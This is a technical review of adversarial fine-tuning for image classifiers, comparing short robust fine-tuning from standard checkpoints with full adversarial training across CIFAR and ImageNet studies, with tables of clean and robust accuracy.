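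Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tracked the neural tangent kernel of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs under both ordinary and adversarial training, but the two final kernels differed. In another run, training switched from clean to adversarial images after 50 of 100 epochs. The kernel then moved towards the adversarial one, but this change was small compared with the change in the first epochs of training. By this measure, ordinary weights are much closer to a robust solution than random weights are, as feature purification implies. With a budget of 8/255, the two kernels were slightly further apart and the adversarial one took longer to settle, so larger budgets may need longer fine-tuning.

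*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a different account of when the kernels separate. In its 200-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, ordinary and adversarial training reached nearly the same kernel early on. The kernels then barely changed until the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, after which they became very different from each other. This suggests that clean images can replace adversarial ones for the first half of training, which the researchers tested. Switching from clean to adversarial images at epoch 100 reduced training time to 64% of the original, and switching at epoch 140 reduced it to 49%, with similar final accuracy in both cases.

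Li and colleagues' switch at epoch 140 came well after the learning-rate cut, which is when Gupta and colleagues' switches failed. The learning rates over the remaining 60 epochs add up to 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Gupta and colleagues' failed switch at epoch 102. When Li and colleagues waited until epoch 160, leaving a sum of 0.04, accuracy fell slightly. The two sets of results are compatible if a network needs a sum of roughly 0.1 or more, though the comparison is rough because the architectures differ. The weights of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network may therefore need to move much less than they could in Gupta and colleagues' successful runs, which had sums of at least 1.6.

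Loo and colleagues also froze the kernel and trained a linear model on its features, using adversarial images at 4/255. The results suggest that ordinary features are a very good basis for robustness.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Adversarial training | 81.2% | 57.5% |
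| No frozen kernel, usual adversarial training | 81.6% | 51.8% |

The 76.2% is hard to trust because a model trained only on clean images with the same ordinary kernel scored 41.4%, even though ordinary training without a frozen kernel gives almost no robustness. A simpler explanation is that PGD often fails to find the harmful perturbations in these linear models. Loo and colleagues warn that the attack is unproven against such models. The failure of random weights is more credible, and it agrees with a second theorem by Allen-Zhu and Li, that no model using the fixed kernel of a random two-layer network can be robust on their data.

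There is still little theory about the kernels of ordinary networks. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes robustness analyses of ordinarily trained models as scarce, even in the simplified setting where the kernel stays fixed. It also cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually reduces robustness, which is consistent with the case for stopping early.

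### Where clean and adversarial gradients conflict

If ordinary features need only a small correction, it is less obvious why making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy so much. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, blame a conflict between the gradient of the clean loss, $g_c$, and that of the adversarial loss, $g_a$. They measure it as

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\bigl(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\bigr)$$

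and prove an upper limit proportional to $d^2\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the limit. An upper limit alone does not show that the conflict grows, but $\mu$ did grow almost with the square of the budget when they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten ones from twos.

For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, which shows where the conflict comes from:

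$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(-y(w^\top x+b)+\epsilon\|w\|_1\right)\right)$$

The term $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the attack in effect adds a penalty of $\epsilon$ for every unit of weight. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a pixel's average association with the correct label is 0.4. Both losses push the pixel's weight up, the clean loss with a strength of about 0.4 and the adversarial loss with a strength of about 0.3. If the association is only 0.03, the clean loss still pushes the weight up slightly, but the adversarial loss pushes it down with a strength of about 0.07.

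The two losses therefore push the weights on strong features in the same direction and the weights on weak features in opposite directions. Many small weights on weak features are the linear equivalent of a dense mixture, so gradient conflict and feature purification partly describe the same thing. A larger perturbation budget puts more features below the threshold, including some that help the network classify clean images.

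Measurements on deep networks are less direct. A large $\mu$ does not establish that the gradients are opposed, because it can also come from large gradients that point in fairly similar directions. Xue and colleagues measured $\mu$ on CIFAR networks during adversarial training, and Xu and colleagues developed AutoLoRa after finding divergent gradients while fine-tuning networks that were already robust. Neither result shows that the gradients oppose each other at an ordinary checkpoint. The clean gradient should be close to zero at the end of ordinary training, so its direction means little until adversarial training has moved the weights.

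Some evidence suggests that the conflict does harm. To reduce it, Xue and colleagues add enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to keep the angle between them small, and they report better clean and robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that TWINS had less divergent gradients and higher robust accuracy than plain fine-tuning, though TWINS also differs in other ways.

### Matching the explanations to the results

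Feature purification best explains why ten epochs can be enough on familiar classes. It also explains why Hua and colleagues got almost no robustness by training only a new output layer, since the harmful mixtures are in the layers below. But it does not predict the loss of clean accuracy. In the theorem, the final network is almost perfect on both clean and perturbed images, whereas the ten-epoch recipe lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nearly 14 points. Gradient conflict predicts such a loss and predicts that it grows with the perturbation budget, as it did when Jeddi and colleagues raised the budget used in training from 8/255 to 10/255.

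Purification also works only if the network has already learned useful features. An ImageNet network has probably not learned many of the details that distinguish one aircraft variant from another, and these may be weak features that a strong attack can hide. Ngnawé and colleagues similarly suggest that a constant perturbation budget distorts the features needed for the new task and so delays learning. Their epsilon schedule restores the order in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, with ordinary training on the task before adversarial training.

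The collapse after an abrupt switch on Cars is harder to explain. By epoch 12, the network had learned the car models from clean images, so if purification were all that mattered, the switch should have worked. High curvature could explain the sudden rise in loss, and increasing the budget gradually would give the network time to flatten the loss before full-strength attacks begin. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also have high curvature, and they recovered from the same kind of switch. Curvature may therefore determine how sharply the loss rises at first, but not whether the network recovers.

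## Which checkpoint to start from

If adversarial fine-tuning mostly cleans up features that a network already has, a checkpoint with better features should give a more robust network. Training on more images is the usual way to get better features, but the evidence that it helps here is mixed and varies by architecture. Checkpoints that are already robust adapt faster, and several of the best-known results on quick fine-tuning depend on them.

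### More pre-training images

Jeddi and colleagues tried starting from checkpoints whose standard training had included extra images. Robust accuracy rose by about one point on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, and from 43.0% to 50.5% on ImageNet with about a billion. The extra images did not lengthen the adversarial stage, which used only the original dataset.

The CIFAR-10 gain is small enough to be due to chance. It is also small compared with the gain of nearly seven points in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues got by adding the same number of images to adversarial training with early stopping. The networks differ, but extra images seem to help much more when they are used in the adversarial stage.

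The ImageNet gain is too large to be chance, though part of it comes from better classification. The usual checkpoint gave 69.5% clean accuracy, and 62% of the correctly classified images stayed correct under attack. The billion-image checkpoint gave 74.5% clean accuracy, which at the same rate would mean 46.1% robust accuracy. So about three of the 7.5 points come from classifying more clean images correctly, and the rest from resisting more attacks.

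Singh, Croce and Hein (*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, 2023) found no such benefit. They adversarially trained standard-trained checkpoints on ImageNet for 50 or 300 epochs at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which is clean initialisation rather than short fine-tuning. Three runs started from checkpoints pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the full collection of about 14 million images, and then on standard ImageNet. The table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

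| Network | Adversarial epochs | Standard ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| ViT-B | 50 | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 48.6% | 48.3% |

The disagreement may come partly from the length of the adversarial stage. Ten epochs leave a network fairly close to its starting weights, so a better checkpoint should still have an advantage at the end, while 50 epochs give the weaker checkpoint time to catch up. The amount of data also differs, since a billion images is about 70 times the size of ImageNet-21k. Jeddi and colleagues also tested only at 2/255, where robust accuracy follows clean accuracy more closely.

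Their billion-image checkpoint was also trained with a different method, which learned partly from unlabelled or loosely labelled images, so the checkpoints differed in more than the amount of data. A ten-epoch run from the ImageNet-21k weights would help separate these explanations, but neither group reports one.

A small change to the architecture had a much larger effect in Singh and colleagues' experiments. They replaced the single layer that first processes a ViT's image patches with a short stack of small convolutions. This raised the robust accuracy of ViT-S, a smaller version, from 39.1% to 44.3% after 50 adversarial epochs, with only 8% more computation in the network. However, no ready-made checkpoint existed for the altered design, so the researchers first had to train it normally for 100 epochs. ConvNeXt-T, which is already convolutional, gained less than a point from a similar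 change.

### Early studies that started from robust weights

The idea that pre-training helps robustness is older than the ten-epoch recipe, but the two studies that later papers usually cite for it used adversarial pre-training. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it for five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They compared it with networks adversarially trained from scratch for 100 epochs, using PGD-20 at 8/255 as the test attack.

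| Training | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% / 45.8% | 59.1% / 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training, then five epochs | 87.1% / 57.4% | 59.2% / 33.5% |

The CIFAR-10 baseline had probably overfitted, since Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with the same architecture by training from scratch and stopping early. So on CIFAR-10, robust pre-training mainly reduced the number of epochs on the new dataset.

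Hendrycks and colleagues froze a robust pre-trained network and adversarially trained only its output layer, which gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Hua and colleagues tried this with a standard-trained transformer, they got less than 2%. Similarity between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 explains little of the benefit of robust pre-training, since removing 153 related ImageNet classes beforehand lowered robust accuracy by only about one point in a smaller network.

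Hendrycks and colleagues also tried pre-training without attacks and report, without figures, that it gave little robustness. The short fine-tuning stage may explain this. Their learning rate of 0.001, summed over five epochs, comes to at most 0.005, while ordinary CIFAR-10 networks trained with SGD seemed to need a sum of roughly 0.1 to become robust. If the model pre-trained without attacks got the same five epochs, its weights could hardly change, so the result is weak evidence against standard checkpoints.

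*Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also used attacks during pre-training, with self-supervised tasks that need no human labels, such as recognizing how far an image is rotated. Singh and colleagues describe both studies as starting from "a standard classifier", but the main results of both come from robust checkpoints, so neither study shows that a few adversarial epochs are enough for a standard-trained network.

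### Forty checkpoints on six small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* allows a more direct comparison of ordinary and robust checkpoints. Its six small datasets include Aircraft, Cars and a set of satellite images. The researchers fine-tuned each of the 40 checkpoints with the usual adversarial loss and with TRADES, using ten attack steps and a budget of 4/255. They trained the whole model for 5 epochs and for 50 epochs, and only the output layer for 50 epochs.

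The benchmark tests each network on clean images, on images with ordinary damage such as blur or snow, and under AutoAttack with three kinds of limit. These are the usual l-infinity limit, an l-1 limit on the sum of the absolute changes, and an l-2 limit on the square root of the sum of their squares. Each network therefore has five accuracies per dataset and 30 in all. The benchmark reports their sum, which can be divided by 30 to get the mean accuracy.

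Only a fifth of that mean comes from the kind of attack used in training, so the mean is not the same as robust accuracy. Still, networks that did well on one kind of test usually did well on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8.

The table shows mean accuracy after 5 and 50 epochs for some of the networks fine-tuned with TRADES. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Ordinary, standard ImageNet | Ordinary, ImageNet-21k | Robust, standard ImageNet |
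|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 21.4% / 54.7% | 19.3% / 66.0% | 11.2% / 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 18.4% / 52.0% | 3.8% / 50.2% | 20.2% / 49.0% |
| ViT-B | 13.9% / 41.7% | 3.0% / 30.7% | 9.5% / 30.9% |
| DeiT-S | 18.0% / 22.9% | not tested | 4.1% / 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.9% / 29.6% | not tested | 14.4% / 32.8% |

ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had the best result, 66.0%. After 50 epochs, convolutional networks ranked first on each of the six datasets. The best robustly pre-trained checkpoint had only the tenth-highest mean, which is further evidence against the claim that robust pre-training is "indispensable".

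More pre-training data helped some networks and hurt others. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of standard ImageNet raised ConvNeXt-B's 50-epoch mean by 11 points but lowered ViT-B's by 11. Across four architectures and both losses, ImageNet-21k did better in only three of eight comparisons. CLIP pre-training on about two billion captioned images brought ConvNeXt-B to 64.7%, slightly below its result with ImageNet-21k, which has a tiny fraction as many images.

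Architecture made a larger and more consistent difference. With ImageNet-21k and TRADES, ConvNeXt-B scored more than twice as high as ViT-B, which is about the same size. Attention layers don't necessarily explain ViT-B's lower score, since the transformer Swin-B reached 60.2% and CoAtNet-2, which combines attention with convolution, reached 62.9%.

The loss mattered about as much as the checkpoint. With the usual adversarial loss, the winning ConvNeXt-B would have scored 53.3%, and the eight highest means all came from TRADES. The advantage of TRADES also weakens the benchmark's recommendation to fine-tune robust checkpoints with a different loss from the one used in pre-training. All five robust checkpoints were pre-trained with the usual loss, so the different loss was always TRADES, which also tended to do better from ordinary checkpoints.

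### Five epochs as a test of a checkpoint

The benchmark calls robust pre-training "the clear winner" when compute for fine-tuning is limited. In its ranking, robust versions of ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 take the top four places after five epochs. The ranking gives a network points for every other network it outperforms on each test, however narrowly, and after five epochs many networks score close to zero on these tests.

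Mean accuracy supports the claim less well. After five epochs, a robust ConvNeXt-T had the highest mean, 25.8%, but an ordinary Swin-B was second with 24.2%. Each of the five robust checkpoints has an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture and pre-training images, which gives ten comparisons across the two losses. Starting from the robust checkpoint gave the higher mean in four of the ten after five epochs and in five after 50. ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 accounted for all four cases at five epochs.

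The larger robust networks may have done badly because they were poorly tuned. Each configuration got 140 minutes of hyperparameter search, whatever the size of the network, so large networks got fewer trials. The benchmark also gives only one result per configuration, so small differences between results mean little.

Five epochs on these datasets is also far less training than five epochs on CIFAR-10. The training sets have between 1,020 and 6,922 images and each batch has 1,042, so five epochs amount to roughly 5 to 35 weight updates. A single CIFAR-10 epoch has 391 updates at a typical batch size of 128, so the ten-epoch recipe makes thousands. The low five-epoch scores are therefore not evidence against that recipe, but they do show that an epoch count copied from CIFAR-10 can be much too small for a dataset of a few thousand images.

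Short runs are a poor guide to which checkpoint to train for longer. Over the 80 combinations of checkpoint and loss, the rank correlation between the 5-epoch and 50-epoch scores is about 0.44. The robust ConvNeXt-T that ranked first after 5 epochs fell to 43rd after 50, while a CoAtNet-2 rose from 32nd to third.

Training only the output layer for 50 epochs is a better predictor, with a rank correlation of about 0.65, and the benchmark recommends it as a test that needs little compute. But in the Caltech256 timings, it took only about a tenth less time than full fine-tuning, so a developer with time to test many checkpoints this way could fully fine-tune almost as many instead.

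### Changing the kind of attack

A robust network usually resists only the kind of perturbation it trained on. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) showed that a very short fine-tuning run can switch a network from resisting one kind to resisting another. On CIFAR-10, the paper used an l-1 budget of 12, which lets an attacker completely change about a dozen of an image's 3,072 colour values. The usual l-infinity budget lets an attacker change every value, but each by at most 8/255, for a total of up to about 96. A network can resist one of these attacks and fail almost completely against the other.

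A large Wide ResNet initially had 65.6% robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 8.1% under l-1 attacks. Three epochs of adversarial training on l-1 attacks raised its l-1 robust accuracy to 70.2%, almost ten points above the previous best for any network, but lowered its l-infinity robust accuracy to 33.9%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the l-1 robust accuracy of the XCiT-S transformer from 2.7% to 33.9% and lowered its l-infinity robust accuracy from 41.7% to 25.2%.

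To keep both kinds of robustness, Croce and Hein trained on one kind of attack per batch and chose the kind with the higher recent error more often. They left out l-2 attacks for a geometric reason. A linear classifier that resists both an l-1 budget $\epsilon_1$ and an l-infinity budget $\epsilon_\infty$ also resists any mixture of the two. The mixtures include every perturbation with an l-2 length up to about

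$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty} = \sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.61$$

which is more than the l-2 budget of 0.5 used in the tests. Deep networks are not linear, but the result held approximately in their experiments. Three epochs of this training raised the share of images on which the large Wide ResNet withstood all three kinds of attack from 8.1% to 51.2%.

These results depend on starting from a robust model. Croce and Hein fine-tuned two versions of a PreAct ResNet-18 in the same way, one from standard training and one already robust to l-infinity attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the share of images the model classifies correctly under all three kinds of attack.

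| Fine-tuning epochs | Ordinary start | Robust start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.6% / 29.8% | 82.3% / 41.2% |
| 5 | 70.6% / 33.4% | 83.0% / 43.1% |
| 10 | 75.4% / 36.9% | 84.0% / 42.8% |
| 15 | 76.0% / 40.0% | 84.6% / 43.2% |

The model fine-tuned from a robust checkpoint had nearly reached its final accuracy after three epochs. At that point, the model fine-tuned from a standard-trained checkpoint was 11 points behind in robust accuracy. After 15 epochs it was still three points behind, and its clean accuracy was almost nine points lower. Training from scratch with the same method for 80 epochs gave 81.9% clean accuracy and 42.4% robust accuracy, so the model that started from the standard-trained checkpoint came fairly close to training from scratch in robust accuracy but not in clean accuracy.

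The learning rate may account for some of the gap. Croce and Hein considered starting rates of 0.01 and 0.05 and cut the rate tenfold after each third of the run. Even with the higher starting rate, the learning rates for each epoch add up to only about 0.06 over a three-epoch run, compared with 0.28 over 15 epochs. A total of 0.06 is enough to adjust a robust network but probably too little for an ordinary one. A schedule designed for ordinary networks might have narrowed the gap, though it is unclear from the table by how much.

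### Moving to a larger perturbation budget

Singh and colleagues took ImageNet networks already adversarially trained at 4/255 and adversarially trained them at 8/255 for 25 more epochs, with a peak learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the original. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 71.7% clean accuracy and 33.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier network, a large XCiT trained from scratch at 8/255 for 110 epochs, reached 69.2% and 28.7%.

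The network had most of that robustness before the extra 25 epochs. A ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs at only 4/255 had 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than the XCiT trained at 8/255. The network they fine-tuned had trained for only 50 epochs at 4/255 and was slightly less robust at that size, so the extra epochs probably added somewhat more than the 2.8 points between 30.4% and 33.2%. They also lowered clean accuracy by nearly four points, from 75.3%.

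## Short fine-tuning, long fine-tuning and training from scratch compared

Fine-tuning a standard checkpoint for ten adversarial epochs makes the network clearly robust, but on CIFAR-10 it ends up about six points behind one trained adversarially from scratch and stopped at the right time. Full-length adversarial training from a standard checkpoint, called clean initialisation, does better. On ImageNet, its robust accuracy is 4.5 to 9.9 points higher than that of training from a random start for the same number of adversarial epochs. Most claims that a short run matches training from scratch rely on a weak baseline, a weak attack or both.

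### Ten epochs against a fair baseline

Four groups trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD at 8/255, so their results fit in one table.

| Training | Starting weights | Adversarial epochs on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-epoch recipe | Ordinary, fully trained | 10 | 51.7% |
| Delayed training, stopped early | Ordinary, partly trained | about 30 | 51.9% |
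| From scratch, best checkpoint | Random | just over 100 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuning after adversarial pre-training on ImageNet | Robust | 5 | 57.4% |

Jeddi and colleagues trained the first network, Gupta and colleagues the second, Rice and colleagues the third, and Hendrycks and colleagues the fourth. Their settings also differ in other ways, so a one-point gap means little, but the two networks that started from standard-trained weights are about six points behind the one trained from scratch. Five epochs were enough only for the network that had already had long adversarial pre-training.

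The recipe leads by almost the same margin over the overfitted network that Jeddi and colleagues used as a baseline, so which method does better depends on the baseline.

The early-stopped network is the fairer baseline for the ten-epoch run. That run stops early by design, so comparing it with a network trained to the end would mix the effect of the starting weights with the effect of early stopping.

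A developer who has been running PGD training to the end would still gain from switching to the fine-tuning recipe. Stopping PGD training when robustness peaks would give a more robust network, but would take far more compute than ten epochs of fine-tuning.

Overfitted baselines can also end up on a leaderboard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists a CIFAR-100 network by Rice and colleagues with 53.8% clean accuracy and 19.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are closer to the results at the end of Rice and colleagues' training run than to those at its best checkpoint, so a new method that beats this entry may have beaten only an overfitted network.

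### A single PGD run

In their 2022 work on quick fine-tuning, Croce and Hein cite the ten-epoch result but note that Jeddi and colleagues tested robustness with only one run of 20-step PGD. Even a longer PGD run leaves a noticeable error in the robustness estimate.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack for the same 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. For eleven networks from RobustBench, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, with an average gap of 3.3 points. The gap differed enough between networks to reverse the order of two of them, as one Wide ResNet was 2.4 points more accurate than a small XCiT transformer under PGD but 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

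CIFAR-10 networks lose similar amounts of robust accuracy. The network that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs from robust weights had 57.4% robust accuracy under PGD and 54.9% on RobustBench. For a larger early-stopped network by Rice and colleagues, the figure fell from a reported 58% to 53.4%. Nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for the ten-epoch recipe, and RobustBench's table of downloadable CIFAR-10 models does not include it.

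Croce and Hein's experiment with a standard-trained PreAct ResNet-18 is the best available substitute. They fine-tuned the network to resist three kinds of perturbation at once and tested it with both versions of APGD from AutoAttack, which they had found to be accurate for adversarially trained networks. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, the network was 5.5 points behind one trained from scratch for 80, which is close to the six-point gap between the Wide ResNets. The task and network differ, but this is some evidence that the gap isn't just a product of one weak test.

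Each extra epoch added about 1.8 points of robust accuracy between three and five epochs, 0.7 between five and ten, and 0.6 between ten and fifteen. Accuracy was still rising at fifteen epochs, so a somewhat longer run may recover much of the difference.

### Adversarial training as the last step

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, used an even shorter run. They compressed ordinary networks to reduce memory use and computation, then adversarially fine-tuned them for three epochs. They used two kinds of compression: quantization, which stores numbers with less precision (here as 8-bit integers), and pruning, which removes parts of the network (here 80% of it).

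They conclude that three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning bring a compressed network to within about five points of full adversarial training. The table compares quantized networks with uncompressed ones trained adversarially from scratch. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under the two APGD attacks at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | From scratch, 20 adversarial epochs | Quantized ordinary network, 3 adversarial epochs |
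|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 75.9% / 20.0% | 80.9% / 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 74.3% / 13.8% | 74.2% / 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 55.1% / 3.1% | 49.5% / 4.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 54.8% / 3.8% | 56.0% / 4.9% |

The fine-tuned networks are more robust than the baseline in every comparison in the table, but the baseline is very weak. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 20.0%, while RobustBench lists 43.2% for even the small network that Wong and colleagues trained with a single-step attack.

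The from-scratch networks had probably barely trained. Thorsteinsson and colleagues used SGD without momentum and cut the learning rate tenfold after only four of the 20 epochs. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and at a typical setting of 0.9 it lets the weights move about ten times as far at the same learning rate. This baseline had too little training, whereas Jeddi and colleagues' had too much, but both make fine-tuning look better than it should.

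The results of their smaller experiments look better but are hard to trust. A quantized ResNet-18 reached 60.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after three epochs, apparently under plain PGD. The attack was probably weak, because the early-stopped Wide ResNet, a much larger network, reached only 57.7%. For one network trained on pictures of clothing, the clean and robust accuracies are both 84.93%, which suggests that either the attack never succeeded or a number was copied incorrectly.

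When Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned a robust, quantized ResNet-18 on clean images, its robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 4.0%, a drop large enough to be credible despite these doubts. Any ordinary fine-tuning, for instance to repair damage from compression, therefore has to come before the adversarial stage.

In *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021) built an automatic system that uses an evolutionary search to find an architecture and train it on clean images, then trains the resulting model adversarially. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 46.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 82.8%.

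The researchers compare this with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, again trained without early stopping. A more useful comparison is with another search method, which tested candidate architectures for robustness during the search, took about 14 days and reached 46.3%. The new system took about two days, but its clean accuracy was ten points lower.

The last step is long, however. In the algorithm as Rawat and colleagues write it, this step processes 46,000 batches of 32 images at each of five perturbation budgets, from 1/255 to 16/255, which is about 147 passes over CIFAR-10 in total. At each budget, the share of adversarial images in a batch rises from zero to a half, so on average a quarter of the images are adversarial. The step therefore uses as many adversarial images as about 37 epochs of ordinary adversarial training.

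Rawat and colleagues gradually increased both the share of adversarial examples in each batch and the perturbation budget to keep training from the standard-trained network stable. Training often collapsed when half of each batch was adversarial from the start, and on many datasets it became unstable when the budget went directly to a value like 16/255. Ngnawé and colleagues' epsilon schedule addressed a similar problem four years later.

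The method did poorly on Food-101, a set of photos of dishes, and on a set of 102 kinds of flower, with robust accuracies of 6.2% and 13.9%. Rawat and colleagues suspect the cause is too few images per class. That is less convincing for Food-101, which has 750 training images per class, more than CIFAR-100's 500. Food-101 may also be hard because its classes can look very similar and the researchers shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. Even the ordinary network recognized only 42.5% of the dishes.

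### Equal numbers of adversarial epochs on ImageNet

The best comparison of starting weights comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained six small networks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They used a two-step attack in training and tested with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. They chose each checkpoint by its robust accuracy on 4,000 separate images, so overfitting at the end of a run should not distort the results.

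They changed one thing at a time. They began with random weights and light augmentation, which only crops each training image at random. They then replaced the random weights with a standard ImageNet checkpoint and added heavy augmentation, which distorts images, erases parts of them and blends them together. Finally, they extended training from 50 to 300 epochs. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. Isotropic ConvNeXt is a convolutional network laid out like a ViT, and "stem" marks a network with the added convolutions at its input.

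| Network | Random start, 50 epochs | Ordinary start, 50 epochs | With heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | With heavy augmentation, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% / 37.1% | 69.4% / 41.6% | 71.0% / 46.5% | 72.4% / 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, stem | 64.2% / 37.6% | 69.1% / 42.2% | 69.1% / 47.5% | 72.7% / 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% / 31.7% | 68.0% / 38.9% | 64.5% / 38.5% | 69.0% / 44.2% |
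| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, stem | 62.1% / 33.5% | 69.5% / 41.8% | 69.5% / 42.1% | 70.2% / 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% / 31.8% | 66.8% / 39.1% | 65.2% / 39.2% | 69.2% / 44.0% |
| ViT-S, stem | 62.8% / 34.4% | 71.2% / 44.3% | 69.9% / 44.0% | 72.5% / 48.1% |

Starting from standard-trained weights rather than from scratch raised robust accuracy by seven points on average, and clean accuracy by five to eight. Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised robust accuracy by just under four points on average. For all six networks, starting from standard-trained weights helped more than the longer training. With 5,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so both effects are larger than sampling noise.

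Heavy augmentation added about five points for the two ConvNeXt-T networks and almost nothing for the other four. Part of that gain comes from the starting weights, because training a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights failed. Singh and colleagues explain that adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to optimize and whole runs can fail, and that a network with a low loss on clean images gets through the early stages more easily.

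The initial weights also affected robustness to attacks not used in training. Against l2-bounded perturbations, ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy rose from 28.9% to 42.4% when it started from standard-trained rather than random weights, while extending training from 50 to 300 epochs left it unchanged at about 38%. ViT-S did not benefit, with 35.5% from random weights and 34.5% from standard-trained ones.

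The 50-epoch columns are equal in adversarial epochs but not in total compute, because training the checkpoint also took compute. An epoch with a two-step attack takes about as much compute as three standard epochs, so the 100 extra standard epochs that the networks with a stem needed are equivalent to about 33 adversarial ones. Training from a random start for that many more epochs would probably have narrowed the gap.

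Results from other groups suggest the same. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained a ConvNeXt-T for 110 epochs with a one-step attack, apparently from random weights, and reached 44.4% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues started from standard-trained weights and trained for 50 epochs, reaching 41.6% without heavy augmentation and 46.5% with it.

Singh and colleagues report no 300-epoch run from random weights, so their table cannot show whether the head start lasts. Results for a larger transformer, ViT-B, suggest it may not. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a ViT-B for 300 epochs, apparently from random weights, and reached 53.5%. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B with a stem for 250 epochs from ordinary weights and reached 54.7%. The stem added 2.6 points after 50 epochs, so without it their network might have reached about 52%, slightly below the other one. The recipes differ in other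 ways, but ordinary weights may mainly save epochs, with little effect on the final result of a very long run.

Singh and colleagues write that earlier attempts at short fine-tuning succeeded "without achieving robustness comparable to full adversarial training", citing Jeddi and colleagues and Croce and Hein. They base this on those older results, as they ran nothing shorter than 50 epochs from a standard checkpoint themselves. On ImageNet, the evidence for ten epochs is still Jeddi and colleagues' PGD test at 2/255, which cannot be compared with AutoAttack results at 4/255.

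### What a longer run adds

Beyond 50 epochs, robust accuracy on ImageNet grows slowly. Going from 50 to 300 epochs is about 2.6 doublings, and the six small networks each gained an average of 0.8 to 2.2 points per doubling. The larger networks' gains were at the lower end of that range. With a stem and an ordinary start, ConvNeXt-B rose from 54.4% after 50 epochs to 56.1% after 250, and ViT-B rose from 52.6% to 54.7%. Singh and colleagues measured only two lengths for each network, so the gains could be larger at first and then shrink.

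Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) concluded in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* that longer training does not help. They took standard ImageNet checkpoints of ViT-B and Swin-B and adversarially trained them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette for 40 epochs, using PGD-10 at 8/255. Doubling this to 80 epochs did not improve robust accuracy under PGD-20 and may have lowered it slightly. Singh and colleagues say their own gains contradict this conclusion.

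Both results can be right because the experiments used different data and augmentation. Mo and colleagues used small datasets and, for this test, only simple augmentation (random crops and flips). On CIFAR-10, a longer run mostly repeats images the network has already seen, which encourages robust overfitting. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images, and heavy augmentation makes each repetition different. Singh and colleagues lengthened only the runs with heavy augmentation, so they showed that the claim does not hold everywhere but did not test it under Mo and colleagues' conditions.

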